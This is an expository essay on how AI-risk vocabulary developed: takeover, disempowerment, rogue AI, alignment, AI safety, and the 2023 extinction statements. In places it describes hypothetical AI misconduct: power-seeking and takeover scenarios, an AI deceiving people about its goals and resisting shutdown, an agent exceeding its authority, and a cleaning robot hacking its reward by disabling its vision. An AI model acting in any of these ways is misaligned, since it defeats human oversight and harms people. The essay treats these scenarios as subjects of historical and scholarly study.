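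Multiplying the six figures gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the six figures as they were, so readers can't tell which premise he changed his mind about. He treated all of these numbers as rough, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can make a conclusion seem too unlikely, a problem Yudkowsky calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Someone who gives each step of a six-step argument an 80% chance will end up with only 26%, and a cautious person may hesitate to say more than 80% about anything. Carlsmith acknowledged the problem and added versions of his argument with fewer steps. He also pointed out that a short argument can hide how many things have to be true at once.

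The term "disempowerment" let him drop several parts of the older story. His scenario didn't require a foom or one AI that dominated the others. He observed that no single person rules the chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees have no power over what humans do to them. The scenario also didn't require much violence, since an AI could gain most of its power by selling valuable goods and services.

Carlsmith still treated power-seeking AI as an adversary. Such an AI would work against the people who wanted to stop it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the effort. People can also fight an adversary, and Carlsmith thought that even after a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, humanity would more likely than not avoid complete disempowerment.

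He limited his concern to *unintentional* disempowerment because he thought that sharing power with AIs might eventually be right, if humanity chose it knowingly. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) likewise separates the claim that misaligned power-seeking will permanently disempower people from the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe. "Takeover" tends to merge the two claims, since few people would question whether a successful takeover was bad.

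### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improved only step by step and no AI ever tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why the economy and the state serve people at all. They think voting, strikes and consumer choices matter less than the fact that companies, governments and armies can't function without human workers. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

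In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. If AI does the work, most of that labour income stops reaching households, and producers have less reason to make what households want. Firms that insist on human supervision lose business to firms that don't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it harder to do without AI later.

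Something similar could happen to states. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes has a reason to educate them and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues note that states living on oil revenue tend to be less responsive, and profits from AI could have the same effect. Even dictators have to take into account that soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated forces might remove that limit.

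Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, an obvious remedy, would leave citizens dependent on the state for their living when the state no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The economic problem becomes a political one when voters have less to bargain with.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but their share of influence shrinks towards zero and most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In *absolute* disempowerment, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them, which could end in extinction. The paper quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50% chance, on top of other dangers, that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that killed everyone.

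The argument's best evidence is the comparison with oil-rich states, and it is mixed. Norway has been rich in oil for half a century and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Institutions can evidently survive a change in where a government gets its money, at least for some decades and while soldiers and officials are still human.

Perhaps the best objection dates from 2019, when Shulman argued in an exchange with Christiano that the halfway states were unstable. People who still had fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, and people who had lost the ability to do so would soon lose nearly everything else. Kulveit and colleagues do suggest AI "delegates" that represent people's interests, but they think competition could push the whole system away from what people want even if each AI did exactly what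 its user asked. For example, an honest AI adviser can tell a shopkeeper that automation is ruining the town, but the shopkeeper will still have to automate if the shop across the road does.

Owning shares might not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

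*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this account and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. But mass unemployment could bring down governments or the financial markets that pay for new computer chips, and progress might then stop before the disempowerment was complete. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that a country that stopped would fall behind the others, but this answer works only if the crisis doesn't reach every country.

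Kasirzadeh's account also ends differently, with a triggering event that causes the irreversible collapse of a society already weakened by small harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies both accounts as "gradual loss of control" and defines that category by a critical event, although Kulveit and colleagues' account doesn't require one.

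### Rogue AIs and human coups

"Rogue AI" again implies that the machine is to blame. In his May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, Yoshua Bengio used the term for an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large part of humanity. The same year, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside listed "rogue AIs" as one of four categories of risk in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, along with malicious use, competitive races and accidents in organizations.

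The two uses of "rogue AI" differ over an AI that a murderous person has told to kill people. Bengio counted this among the ways a rogue AI could arise, while Hendrycks and his co-authors put it under malicious use. The second use is closer to ordinary English, in which a rogue employee is one who disobeys. In both uses, "rogue" describes one system's conduct, so it applies even to an AI that does enormous damage but fails to take over.

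*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the danger that people will use AI to seize power, rather than that a rogue AI will seize it. Someone who seizes a country today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. AI could replace them. Davidson and his co-authors worried about AI workforces that obey only the head of a government or company, secret loyalties that developers might build into a system, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable AI.

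Training AI systems to be obedient guards against their going rogue, but it also makes them useful to someone plotting a coup. Davidson and his co-authors therefore proposed that AI systems should refuse to help with coups and that outsiders should check them for hidden loyalties.

### What counts as a takeover?

| Term | Case B: an AI seizes power and people live in comfort | Case C: people hand over decisions bit by bit | Case D: a small group rules through an obedient AI |
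|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Yes | Not in the usual sense | No |
| Rogue AI | Yes, if losing power counts as catastrophic harm | No | No |
| AI-enabled coup | No | No | Yes, if the group seized power |
| Disempowerment | Yes | Yes, if people can't take their decisions back | Yes, for everyone outside the group |

The entry for case C depends on what "takeover" requires. Cotra's "uprising or coup" requires *intent*, or at least planning by an AI that works against human wishes. The intent doesn't have to be hostile. In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots follow an order to serve people and guard them from harm, so they interfere in every part of life and lobotomize anyone who resists. Most readers would call that a takeover. In case C, no AI needs to have a plan for society as a whole, and without one "takeover" is a metaphor, as when people say cars have taken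 over a city.

A takeover doesn't require *speed*. Bostrom's covert phase could last for years, and Carlsmith's argument works at any pace.

*Illegitimacy* is harder to settle. A coup breaks the law by definition, but an AI might gain power by winning contracts and advising politicians, and every step might be legal. If it deceived people about its goals, their consent doesn't count for much, and "takeover" still seems fair. If it never deceived anyone and people kept renewing the contracts, the case is much closer to C. The difference is whether people knew what they were agreeing to. In case C, they understood each decision but never considered the combined effect, so it is also unclear whether their disempowerment is "unintentional" in Carlsmith's sense.

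In the ordinary sense of the word, a takeover can be reversible. If the people in case B revolt successfully after fifty years, there was still a takeover. That is why Carlsmith had to add "permanently" to his premise. Kulveit and colleagues also speak of permanent disempowerment.

The term "disempowerment" does not clearly cover Case D. Nearly everyone has lost power, but a few people hold all of it, so humanity has not lost its power to machines. Carlsmith's argument leaves this case out because the argument depends on an AI seeking power in ways nobody intended.

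### An adversary, or a trend

Calling the danger a "takeover" makes the AI the culprit and suggests testing it for deception, restricting its access, and keeping the ability to shut it down. Engineers and security officials know how to start on these tasks. But the word also makes listeners think of films. Writers on AI risk disagree about how to handle this, and in March 2022 one of them posted an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum titled *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not*.

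"Disempowerment" suits economists and political scientists better than "takeover" does. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure AI's share of the economy, tax its profits and require human oversight of important decisions. But people can't directly see their share of influence falling. Kulveit and colleagues also list the point at which the loss becomes critical as an open question, so researchers can't tell politicians when the disaster will happen.

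The change to a milder word mostly followed a change in what people expected to happen. Christiano said he abandoned the stereotyped image because he thought it improbable. Kulveit and colleagues warned of an existential catastrophe and possibly extinction, so they can hardly have been trying to sound moderate. Christiano's remark about avoiding arguments over "power" gives some support to the idea that writers wanted to sound respectable, but he was ready to change "influence" when he learned that it had misled people.

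Preparing for one of these dangers may do little about the other. During Bostrom's covert phase, statistics on wages and employment might look normal. In case C, inspectors could examine every AI in the world and find no sign of a plot.

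## Misalignment and AI safety

"Takeover" and "disempowerment" describe what happens to people, but between about 2014 and 2017, researchers who wanted computer scientists to work on the problem began writing about the less dramatic idea of a machine that doesn't do what its designers meant. They called such a machine "misaligned" and the work of preventing this "AI alignment" or "AI safety". Many of them still feared the same disaster, though a reader of their public documents could easily have missed that.

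### From "Friendly" to "aligned"

MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, replaced "Friendly AI" with "aligned AI" in drafts of its research agenda between 23 October and 20 November, according to MIRI's Rob Bensinger in the LessWrong thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*. He gives no year, but the finished agenda came out on 23 December 2014, so the drafts must date from that autumn.

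MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) defines a smarter-than-human system as "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". That is close to the old meaning of "Friendly". The autumn drafts also contained the phrase "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", which is a different standard if the programmers have bad intentions, so people were already using "aligned" in two senses before MIRI published this definition.

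Bensinger recalls that Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, suggested the term to MIRI in 2014. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces the longer phrase "the value alignment problem" to an essay Russell wrote that November. Russell later told another contributor to Bensinger's thread in person that he hadn't coined the name. Nobody seems to know who did. MIRI dropped "value" because it regarded teaching an AI human values as only part of the problem.

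Someone on MIRI's side of these discussions later explained online that the institute had wanted a more neutral word than "Friendly". The old word also suggested that the task was only to give an AI good values, when MIRI meant to include the engineering needed to make a powerful system aim reliably at anything.

Yudkowsky disliked the alternative names. He thought "the control problem", which Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*, suggested wrestling with a rocket that was already pointing the wrong way. He also thought "AI safety" sounded like a separate subject from building AI, although engineers have no theory of "bridge safety" apart from the theory of building bridges that stay up.

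### "Robust and beneficial"

On 11 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organization that works on existential risks, released the open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Galef 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). The letter never mentions extinction, existential risk or superintelligence. It suggests that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and its strongest warning is about "potential pitfalls". It recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which it explains as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

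*Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reported that the letter had over 70 signatories on the first day. The total later passed 8,000. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, the three founders of DeepMind, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bill Hibbard and Ben Goertzel, who had both publicly criticized Yudkowsky's institute, also signed.

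The letter came with a longer list of research topics, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published as an article under the same title. They defined "robust" to mean that the benefits of AI are *guaranteed*, which is a very high standard for software, though it doesn't sound alarming. The list covers the risk of losing control of future AI systems, but Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, found no direct discussion of existential risk in it.

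Despite the letter's mild wording, CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* said it addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control", a phrase that doesn't appear in the letter. The wording did allow people who were very unlikely to agree on a forecast, such as LeCun and Yudkowsky, to support the research without endorsing a prediction of doom.

### A robot in an office

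*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) addressed machine learning researchers. It used "accidents" to mean unintended harm that an AI system causes because of poor design, and illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

- Negative side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
- Reward hacking. The robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
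- Scalable oversight. It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration. It should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift. It has never seen a pet before, so it tries to wash one with soap.

The vase example illustrates the same problem as Yudkowsky's Riemann Hypothesis machine, on a smaller scale. A robot rewarded only for cleaning is indifferent to everything else in the room, so it may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage".

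In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues mentioned superintelligence mainly to set it aside. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them can lead to imprecise speculation. They listed MIRI and Bostrom's institute under the heading "Futurist Community". Critch and Krueger found no direct discussion of existential risk in the paper.

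The smaller example had the scientific advantage that researchers could experiment on it. An obvious remedy for side effects is to penalize the robot for changing its surroundings, but a robot penalized for all change will also try to stop other people from changing things. Its designers could instead compare its effects with what would have happened if it had stood still, though suddenly standing still can cause harm if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Another proposal was to limit the robot's influence, measured by how precisely it can control what happens next. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone. Yudkowsky had suggested counting the grams of matter an action would affect, and fifteen years later a graduate student could test that kind of idea in a simulated room.

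### Christiano's definition, and Dai's objection

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, at first called his subject "AI control". He changed to "alignment" in 2017 after Bensinger objected to "control" in an email discussion. Christiano later thought he had misunderstood what Bensinger meant by "alignment".

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano defined an AI as aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. If the AI buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, the AI is aligned but has made a mistake. Teaching it more about H's tastes would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. If an AI wants something else but its makers have locked it in a secure box, it is under control but not aligned.

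Christiano wanted to separate one urgent problem from problems such as working out what people ought to want, which probably need different methods. He admitted that his definition was "extremely imprecise", since nobody had said exactly what it means for a machine to try or for a person to want something.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and a regular participant in these debates, objected that "AI alignment" already had a broader meaning. Yudkowsky had used it for the whole problem of building advanced AI that "produces good outcomes in the real world". Dai worried that someone would read a hopeful remark about Christiano's work, remember MIRI's definition, and conclude that the harder problem was nearly solved. An AI that faithfully serves a mistaken operator, for example, meets Christiano's standard but may fail MIRI's.

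Christiano thought the broad definition was hopeless, because almost everyone in AI believes that their work leads to good outcomes. The definition would include research on fairness, and even research on making AI more powerful if that helped. He argued that people who accepted such a broad definition couldn't complain when others used "alignment" loosely. Christiano began to say "intent alignment" for his narrower meaning, as he did on AXRP in 2021, but many people kept using "alignment" for both meanings.

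### What happened to "AI safety"

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, gives the fullest account of the milder vocabulary's drawbacks. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he writes that people worried about existential risk adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their field look legitimate by broadening it to include work such as preventing self-driving car crashes. He cites *Concrete Problems* as an example. Its cases of distributional shift include both an agent that overloads a power grid and a language model that produces offensive text.

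Krueger thinks this partly succeeded, and that its success caused the next problem. When he became a research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute, his counterpart, Yarin Gal, described his field as AI safety but didn't accept the label "AI existential safety". People who wanted to discuss existential risk now shared the name "AI safety" with people who didn't, so they needed another one. They tried "long-term safety" for a while, which Krueger disliked because it implied that the danger was far away.

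"AI existential safety" was the more lasting answer. In November 2020, Critch defined it as preventing AI from posing risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance". He scored ten research areas on how much they helped with this, though he called the scores entirely subjective. Robustness to distributional shift, one of the five concrete problems, got 1 out of 10. Critch also thought it was unlikely to be neglected, because companies need robust systems to sell their products. Reducing side effects got 4, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, got 8. If Critch is even roughly right, someone could spend a career on respected AI safety work that does very little to reduce the risk of extinction.

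The Future of Life Institute also became more explicit. Its 2015 letter referred to "pitfalls", while its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) is about existential catastrophe and gives human extinction as its example.

Other people responded with a joking term, "notkilleveryoneism". By March 2023 it was familiar enough for a post on MIRI's website to refer to an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". No company is likely to use the word for its work on offensive text. But it is unsuitable for a grant application, and it excludes cases B, C and D if nobody dies in them. It also doesn't suit someone who thinks misaligned AI would probably leave survivors.

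"Alignment" also became diluted. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* complains that work under that name had come to mean "building a product that people will pay for". Krueger reports a researcher telling him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the reverse. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he calls "alignment" a "dangerous word". The discussion *Don't call it AI alignment* includes a proposal to return to "AI safety" for the field and "AI control" for the technical problem, the two names that "alignment" had displaced.

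A commenter on the Alignment Forum argued that any term for catastrophe loses some of its force when it becomes mainstream, and that "catastrophic risk" would end up covering accidents that kill dozens of people. Critch and Krueger thought "AI safety" should cover any safety problem with AI, large or small, as it would in ordinary English, and that people who mean extinction should add a word.

### Tactics or progress?

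The best direct evidence that researchers chose mild language to win over academics concerns a slightly later paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). Hendrycks, who wrote it with three others, later explained in a series of posts that much of its academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". Two of his co-authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on *Concrete Problems*. This overlap doesn't prove that they had the same motive in 2016, but it makes that a reasonable suggestion. Critch and Krueger also thought that the subject's association with science fiction had deterred some academics.

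Academics may have been less uncomfortable with talk of catastrophe than this assumes. Critch and Krueger cite a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Nearly half wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI.

The rival explanation is that the science had changed. Burden dates the first formal work on these dangers to the 2000s, when it relied on decision theory and probability because there were no suitable machines to study. By 2016, some systems learned by trial and error to earn rewards, and designers could study how those systems cheated. Amodei and colleagues gave this reason themselves. They wanted problems "ready for experimentation today" and expected those problems to grow as AI systems became more autonomous and worked in more complicated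 surroundings.

People kept using the new words when talking among themselves, which they would not have done if the words had been only a disguise. The *AI Alignment Forum*, which opened in 2018 for specialists who needed no reassurance, used the new term in its name, and its founders announced that their first priority was "obviously to avert catastrophic outcomes". GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a page for donors, says Bostrom's argument is about an agent with "misaligned" objectives that could cause human extinction. These writers saw misalignment as the cause and extinction as the possible effect, and they were willing to use both words together.

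Some wording changes that look tactical also have ordinary explanations. In 2016 MIRI announced a new title for its agenda, replacing "Aligning Superintelligence" with "Aligning Machine Intelligence". MIRI said it wanted to distinguish the agenda from a second one, although the change can look like an attempt to seem less eccentric.

The technical explanation accounts well for the choice of problems in *Concrete Problems*, but it doesn't fully explain why the paper says so little about where those problems might lead. The wish to be taken seriously probably played a part in that.

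### Misaligned, or only mistaken?

In case A, an AI with its own goals kills everyone, so it is misaligned by every definition. But an aligned AI could have built it. Christiano noted that an AI trying to help might build a second AI to assist it and get that AI's goals wrong.

In Case B, an AI seizes power and keeps people comfortable. The AI is misaligned under Christiano's definition if its operators never wanted it to rule. Under MIRI's definition, whether it is misaligned depends on whether it is "beneficial" for people to be comfortable but powerless.

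Case E fits the word "accident" best. An agent exceeds its authority and damages several companies before its operators stop it. Whether it was misaligned depends on why it did this. It was misaligned if it knew that its operators would object and carried on for reasons of its own, but aligned and incompetent if it misread its instructions. The damage can't settle the question, because the companies' losses could be the same either way.

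In case C, people hand over their decisions bit by bit, and there may be no misaligned system. Critch complained that alignment research mostly studied one person with one AI. To illustrate the larger problem, he and Krueger describe Alice, who runs a small business and writes a blog to attract customers. She lets a firm that specializes in search rankings design the page. When she falls behind her competitors, she lets it choose the headlines, and eventually it writes every post. The firm did what she asked at each step, and an AI in its place could be perfectly aligned with Alice and still replace her.

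In case D, a small group rules permanently through an obedient AI. MIRI defines an aligned AI as one that pursues beneficial goals, so this AI is misaligned unless the tyranny is good for people. Under Christiano's definition, it is aligned as long as it is trying to do what the tyrants want. Case D is not an accident, because the AI's designers got what they intended. One researcher who excludes deliberate misuse from "safety" admits that the exclusion sounds odd, but compares it to "nuclear weapons safety", which doesn't cover a launch that a government has authorized. Critch's definition of "AI existential safety" doesn't depend on whether the AI was following orders, so it covers case D for anyone who thinks permanent tyranny is about as bad as extinction.

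## Extinction in public statements

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors left a full discussion of existential risk out of a paper because many of its academic readers would not have been receptive to it. In March 2023 an open letter about AI made headlines without using the word "extinction". On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directed, published a one-sentence statement about "the risk of extinction from AI". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

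### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. It also asked for new regulators, independent audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm.

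The letter lists four fears as questions. Should people let machines flood "our information channels with propaganda and untruth"? Should they automate every job, including the fulfilling ones? Should they develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should they risk "loss of control of our civilization"?

In 2023, people could already picture the dangers of propaganda and lost jobs. Loss of control of civilization fits both case B, in which an AI seizes power and people live on in comfort, and case C, in which people hand over their decisions bit by bit. "Replace us" may or may not mean that people die, since a replaced worker usually survives. The word "catastrophic" appears once, in a remark about other technologies that society has held back. The letter also calls the competition between laboratories an "out-of-control race", which implies that people had already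 lost control of an industry.

By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Few came from the leading laboratories, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). This is unsurprising, because the letter called for a halt to their main work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

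The request was specific enough that the public could see it had failed. At the end of May, Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* noted that there was still no moratorium.

### Twenty-two words

In the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, the signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

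"Mitigating" sets no standard, so someone who wants a slightly larger research budget and someone who wants a worldwide ban can both sign. "The risk of extinction" is given no probability. "Should be a global priority" doesn't specify whose priority, whereas the March letter was addressed to laboratories and, if they didn't act, to governments.

The comparison at the end is harder to interpret because it puts a risk of extinction beside pandemics and nuclear war, which could kill hundreds of millions of people but would probably not end the species. Read strictly, the sentence compares how much attention the three risks deserve, not how bad they would be. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) blurred this distinction with a headline that put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War".

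| | March letter | May statement |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Risks to society and humanity, including loss of control of civilization | Extinction |
| Comparison | Human cloning, altering inherited genes, making viruses more dangerous for research, eugenics | Pandemics, nuclear war |
| Request | A pause of at least six months, followed by regulation | That reducing the risk be a global priority |
| Addressed to | AI laboratories, then governments | Nobody in particular |
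| Early signatures | 27,565 by 5 May | More than 350 on 30 May |

The two sets of comparisons suggest different policies. The March signatories compared AI to practices that societies had decided to restrict, and thought AI companies could show the same restraint. Pandemics and nuclear war are disasters that governments prepare for and try to prevent, which they can do without telling any company to stop work.

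### Why one sentence, and why that word

Hendrycks told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who shared a general worry but disagreed about particular risks and remedies. He had avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because a long list "dilutes the message". He also told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that people might object to small details of a longer text.

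His reasons for using one sentence don't explain why it had to be about extinction. "The risk of serious harm from AI" would have been just as short, and more people would have agreed with it. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes an email in which Hendrycks came closer to an explanation, writing that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

David Krueger, who says he initiated the statement, later told Canadian parliamentarians that human extinction had been "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they brought it up. If he is right, a milder word than "extinction" would have left the taboo in place.

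The statement's preamble gives the related aim of creating "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Researchers may each worry about extinction but keep quiet because they assume the others would laugh, and the silence seems to confirm the assumption. If they all sign a statement on the same day, each learns that the others worry too, and knows that the others have learned the same. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private.

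The preamble originally referred to "AI's most severe risks", as quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The Center's page now reads "advanced AI's", which makes it clearer that the signatories weren't warning about the chatbots of 2023.

Geoffrey Hinton signed the statement, having left Google that month so that he could speak freely. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the American congressman Ted Lieu, a former president of Estonia and several professors at Chinese universities. Bengio and Russell signed both texts. Musk and Wozniak were not among the first signatories in May, and nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

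A statement that so many people can accept may mean different things to them. Yudkowsky told Fast Company that it sounds true both to someone who thinks the problem is "sorta under control" and to someone who expects AI to kill everyone by default. The security expert Bruce Schneier had also signed. Two days later, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had agreed to group AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, but he had skimmed over the word "extinction" and was surprised when headlines around the world used it.

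Schneier's mistake shows that the list of names is weaker evidence than it looks. Hundreds of prominent people were willing to sign a statement that used the word "extinction", but their signatures don't show how likely any of them thought it was. A survey would have been more useful for that.

### From laughter to a summit

In March 2023, a reporter at a White House press conference asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die" because of AI. Krueger (2023) recalled the following month, in *Facing AI extinction*, that the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, couldn't help laughing. When reporters asked her about the May statement, she replied that people must reduce the risks of AI to seize its opportunities.

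Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister, wrote that his government was looking at the statement very carefully. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety that autumn. On 12 June António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that the loudest warnings about AI were coming from its developers, and repeated their comparison with nuclear war. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement aloud in her annual speech to the European Parliament.

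None of this proves that the statement changed government policy. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), published the same day as the statement, pointed out that Downing Street had already invoked extinction and that a White House strategy document had mentioned it. Sunak had also met Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before. The statement probably helped politicians who were already interested, because they could now quote scientists instead of raising an outlandish fear themselves. The declaration that governments signed at the British summit used "catastrophic", not "extinction".

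### What "extinction" gains and leaves out

Most people already know the word "extinction" from species such as the dodo, but "existential risk" has to be explained. "Extinction" also avoids the dispute about what humanity's "potential" is. A constitutional lawyer, a climate campaigner and the head of an AI company may want very different futures, but they all want to prevent human extinction, and they don't have to agree on the value of unborn people to want this.

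In case A, where an AI kills everyone and carries on with goals of its own, the word "extinction" clearly applies to humans. Bostrom's wording had left room for doubt because it referred to intelligent life from Earth, which could include the AI.

But "extinction" doesn't describe cases B, C and D, because people in all three are still alive. In case D, a small group rules the world permanently through an obedient AI. A company head could sign a statement about "extinction from AI" without saying anything about who should control an AI that does obey. Case C might eventually end in extinction if people could no longer afford food and land, but anyone who waited for the word to apply would have missed the years when people could still act.

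If an AI killed 99.99% of humanity, that would not count as extinction, because about 800,000 people would be left and the species might recover.

The organisers knew about these other dangers. In the press release, Hendrycks lists "disempowerment", malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks, separate from the threat to human existence. Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that even if companies kept control of superintelligence at first, he would still expect "the wholesale replacement of humans with AI throughout society". Political power would then pass to systems that make decisions too quickly for people to take part. This outcome is close to case C. Krueger apparently thought it was likely, but it isn't in the sentence he initiated.

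### "Not abt Skynet"

The best-known criticism came before the May statement, on 31 March, when Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the pause letter in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. The letter's first footnote cites their paper "Stochastic Parrots", but they thought the letter's signatories had missed the point. They accused the signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype" and of ignoring harms that were already happening. Companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data, synthetic media was spreading, and power was concentrating in a few hands.

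When the Center's statement came out, Bender wrote that people should worry about what corporations do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet". Lazar and his co-authors said that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. The world was still in a pandemic, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They argued that runaway AI was less pressing because most of the signatories probably believed it was some way off and would need a scientific advance nobody could yet foresee. Lajoie and Sridhar, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, also objected to the focus on a rogue superintelligence, although both work at Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio was scientific director. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) again argued for dealing with present harms first, partly because researchers had limited resources.

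The signatories denied that anyone had to choose. The press release called it "crucial" to address the harms people were already suffering. Meyer asked the environmentalist Bill McKibben whether signing took attention away from the climate. McKibben answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time. In an essay, Krueger (2026) argued that extinction should be an "overriding priority", because other efforts at resilience are "meaningless if humanity goes extinct". This is a stronger claim than the 2023 sentence, which put AI alongside other risks. The argument also depends on how likely extinction is, since a large enough asteroid impact would make almost any project meaningless too.

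Later survey experiments found little sign that talk of extinction distracts people. But Gebru and her co-authors had another complaint, which those experiments didn't test. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". The phrase "extinction from AI" mentions the artifact but not the builders. Yudkowsky and Krueger blame the companies anyway, loudly and often, but the executives who signed the statement could agree with all of it without accepting any blame.

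### Does doom sell?

Many critics suspected that the companies were advertising, since a product that might end the world would have to be very powerful, which would appeal to investors. Meyer thought the lack of detail had attracted people like Altman, because the statement "bigs up" the technology without limiting what AI companies may do.

The behaviour of the company heads gives the advertising theory some support. They signed the sentence, which would not interrupt their business, but had not signed the earlier letter, which would have. However, most of the professors who signed had no product to sell, and Hinton had just given up his job at Google. Meta's leaders did not sign, although Meta had products to sell. Hendrycks's remark about private worries also counts against the theory, because private worries would not serve as advertising. The theory may explain why the executives found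 the sentence easy to sign, but it does not explain why anyone wrote it.

Altman also supported government licences for the makers of large models. Licensing would burden any company, but a large one could bear it more easily than a small competitor, so his support doesn't establish his motives.

### Testing a claim about the end of the world

Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. Roose wrote that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen". Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, responded to the statement with a letter to his readers titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, and called for a conversation about realistic risks instead.

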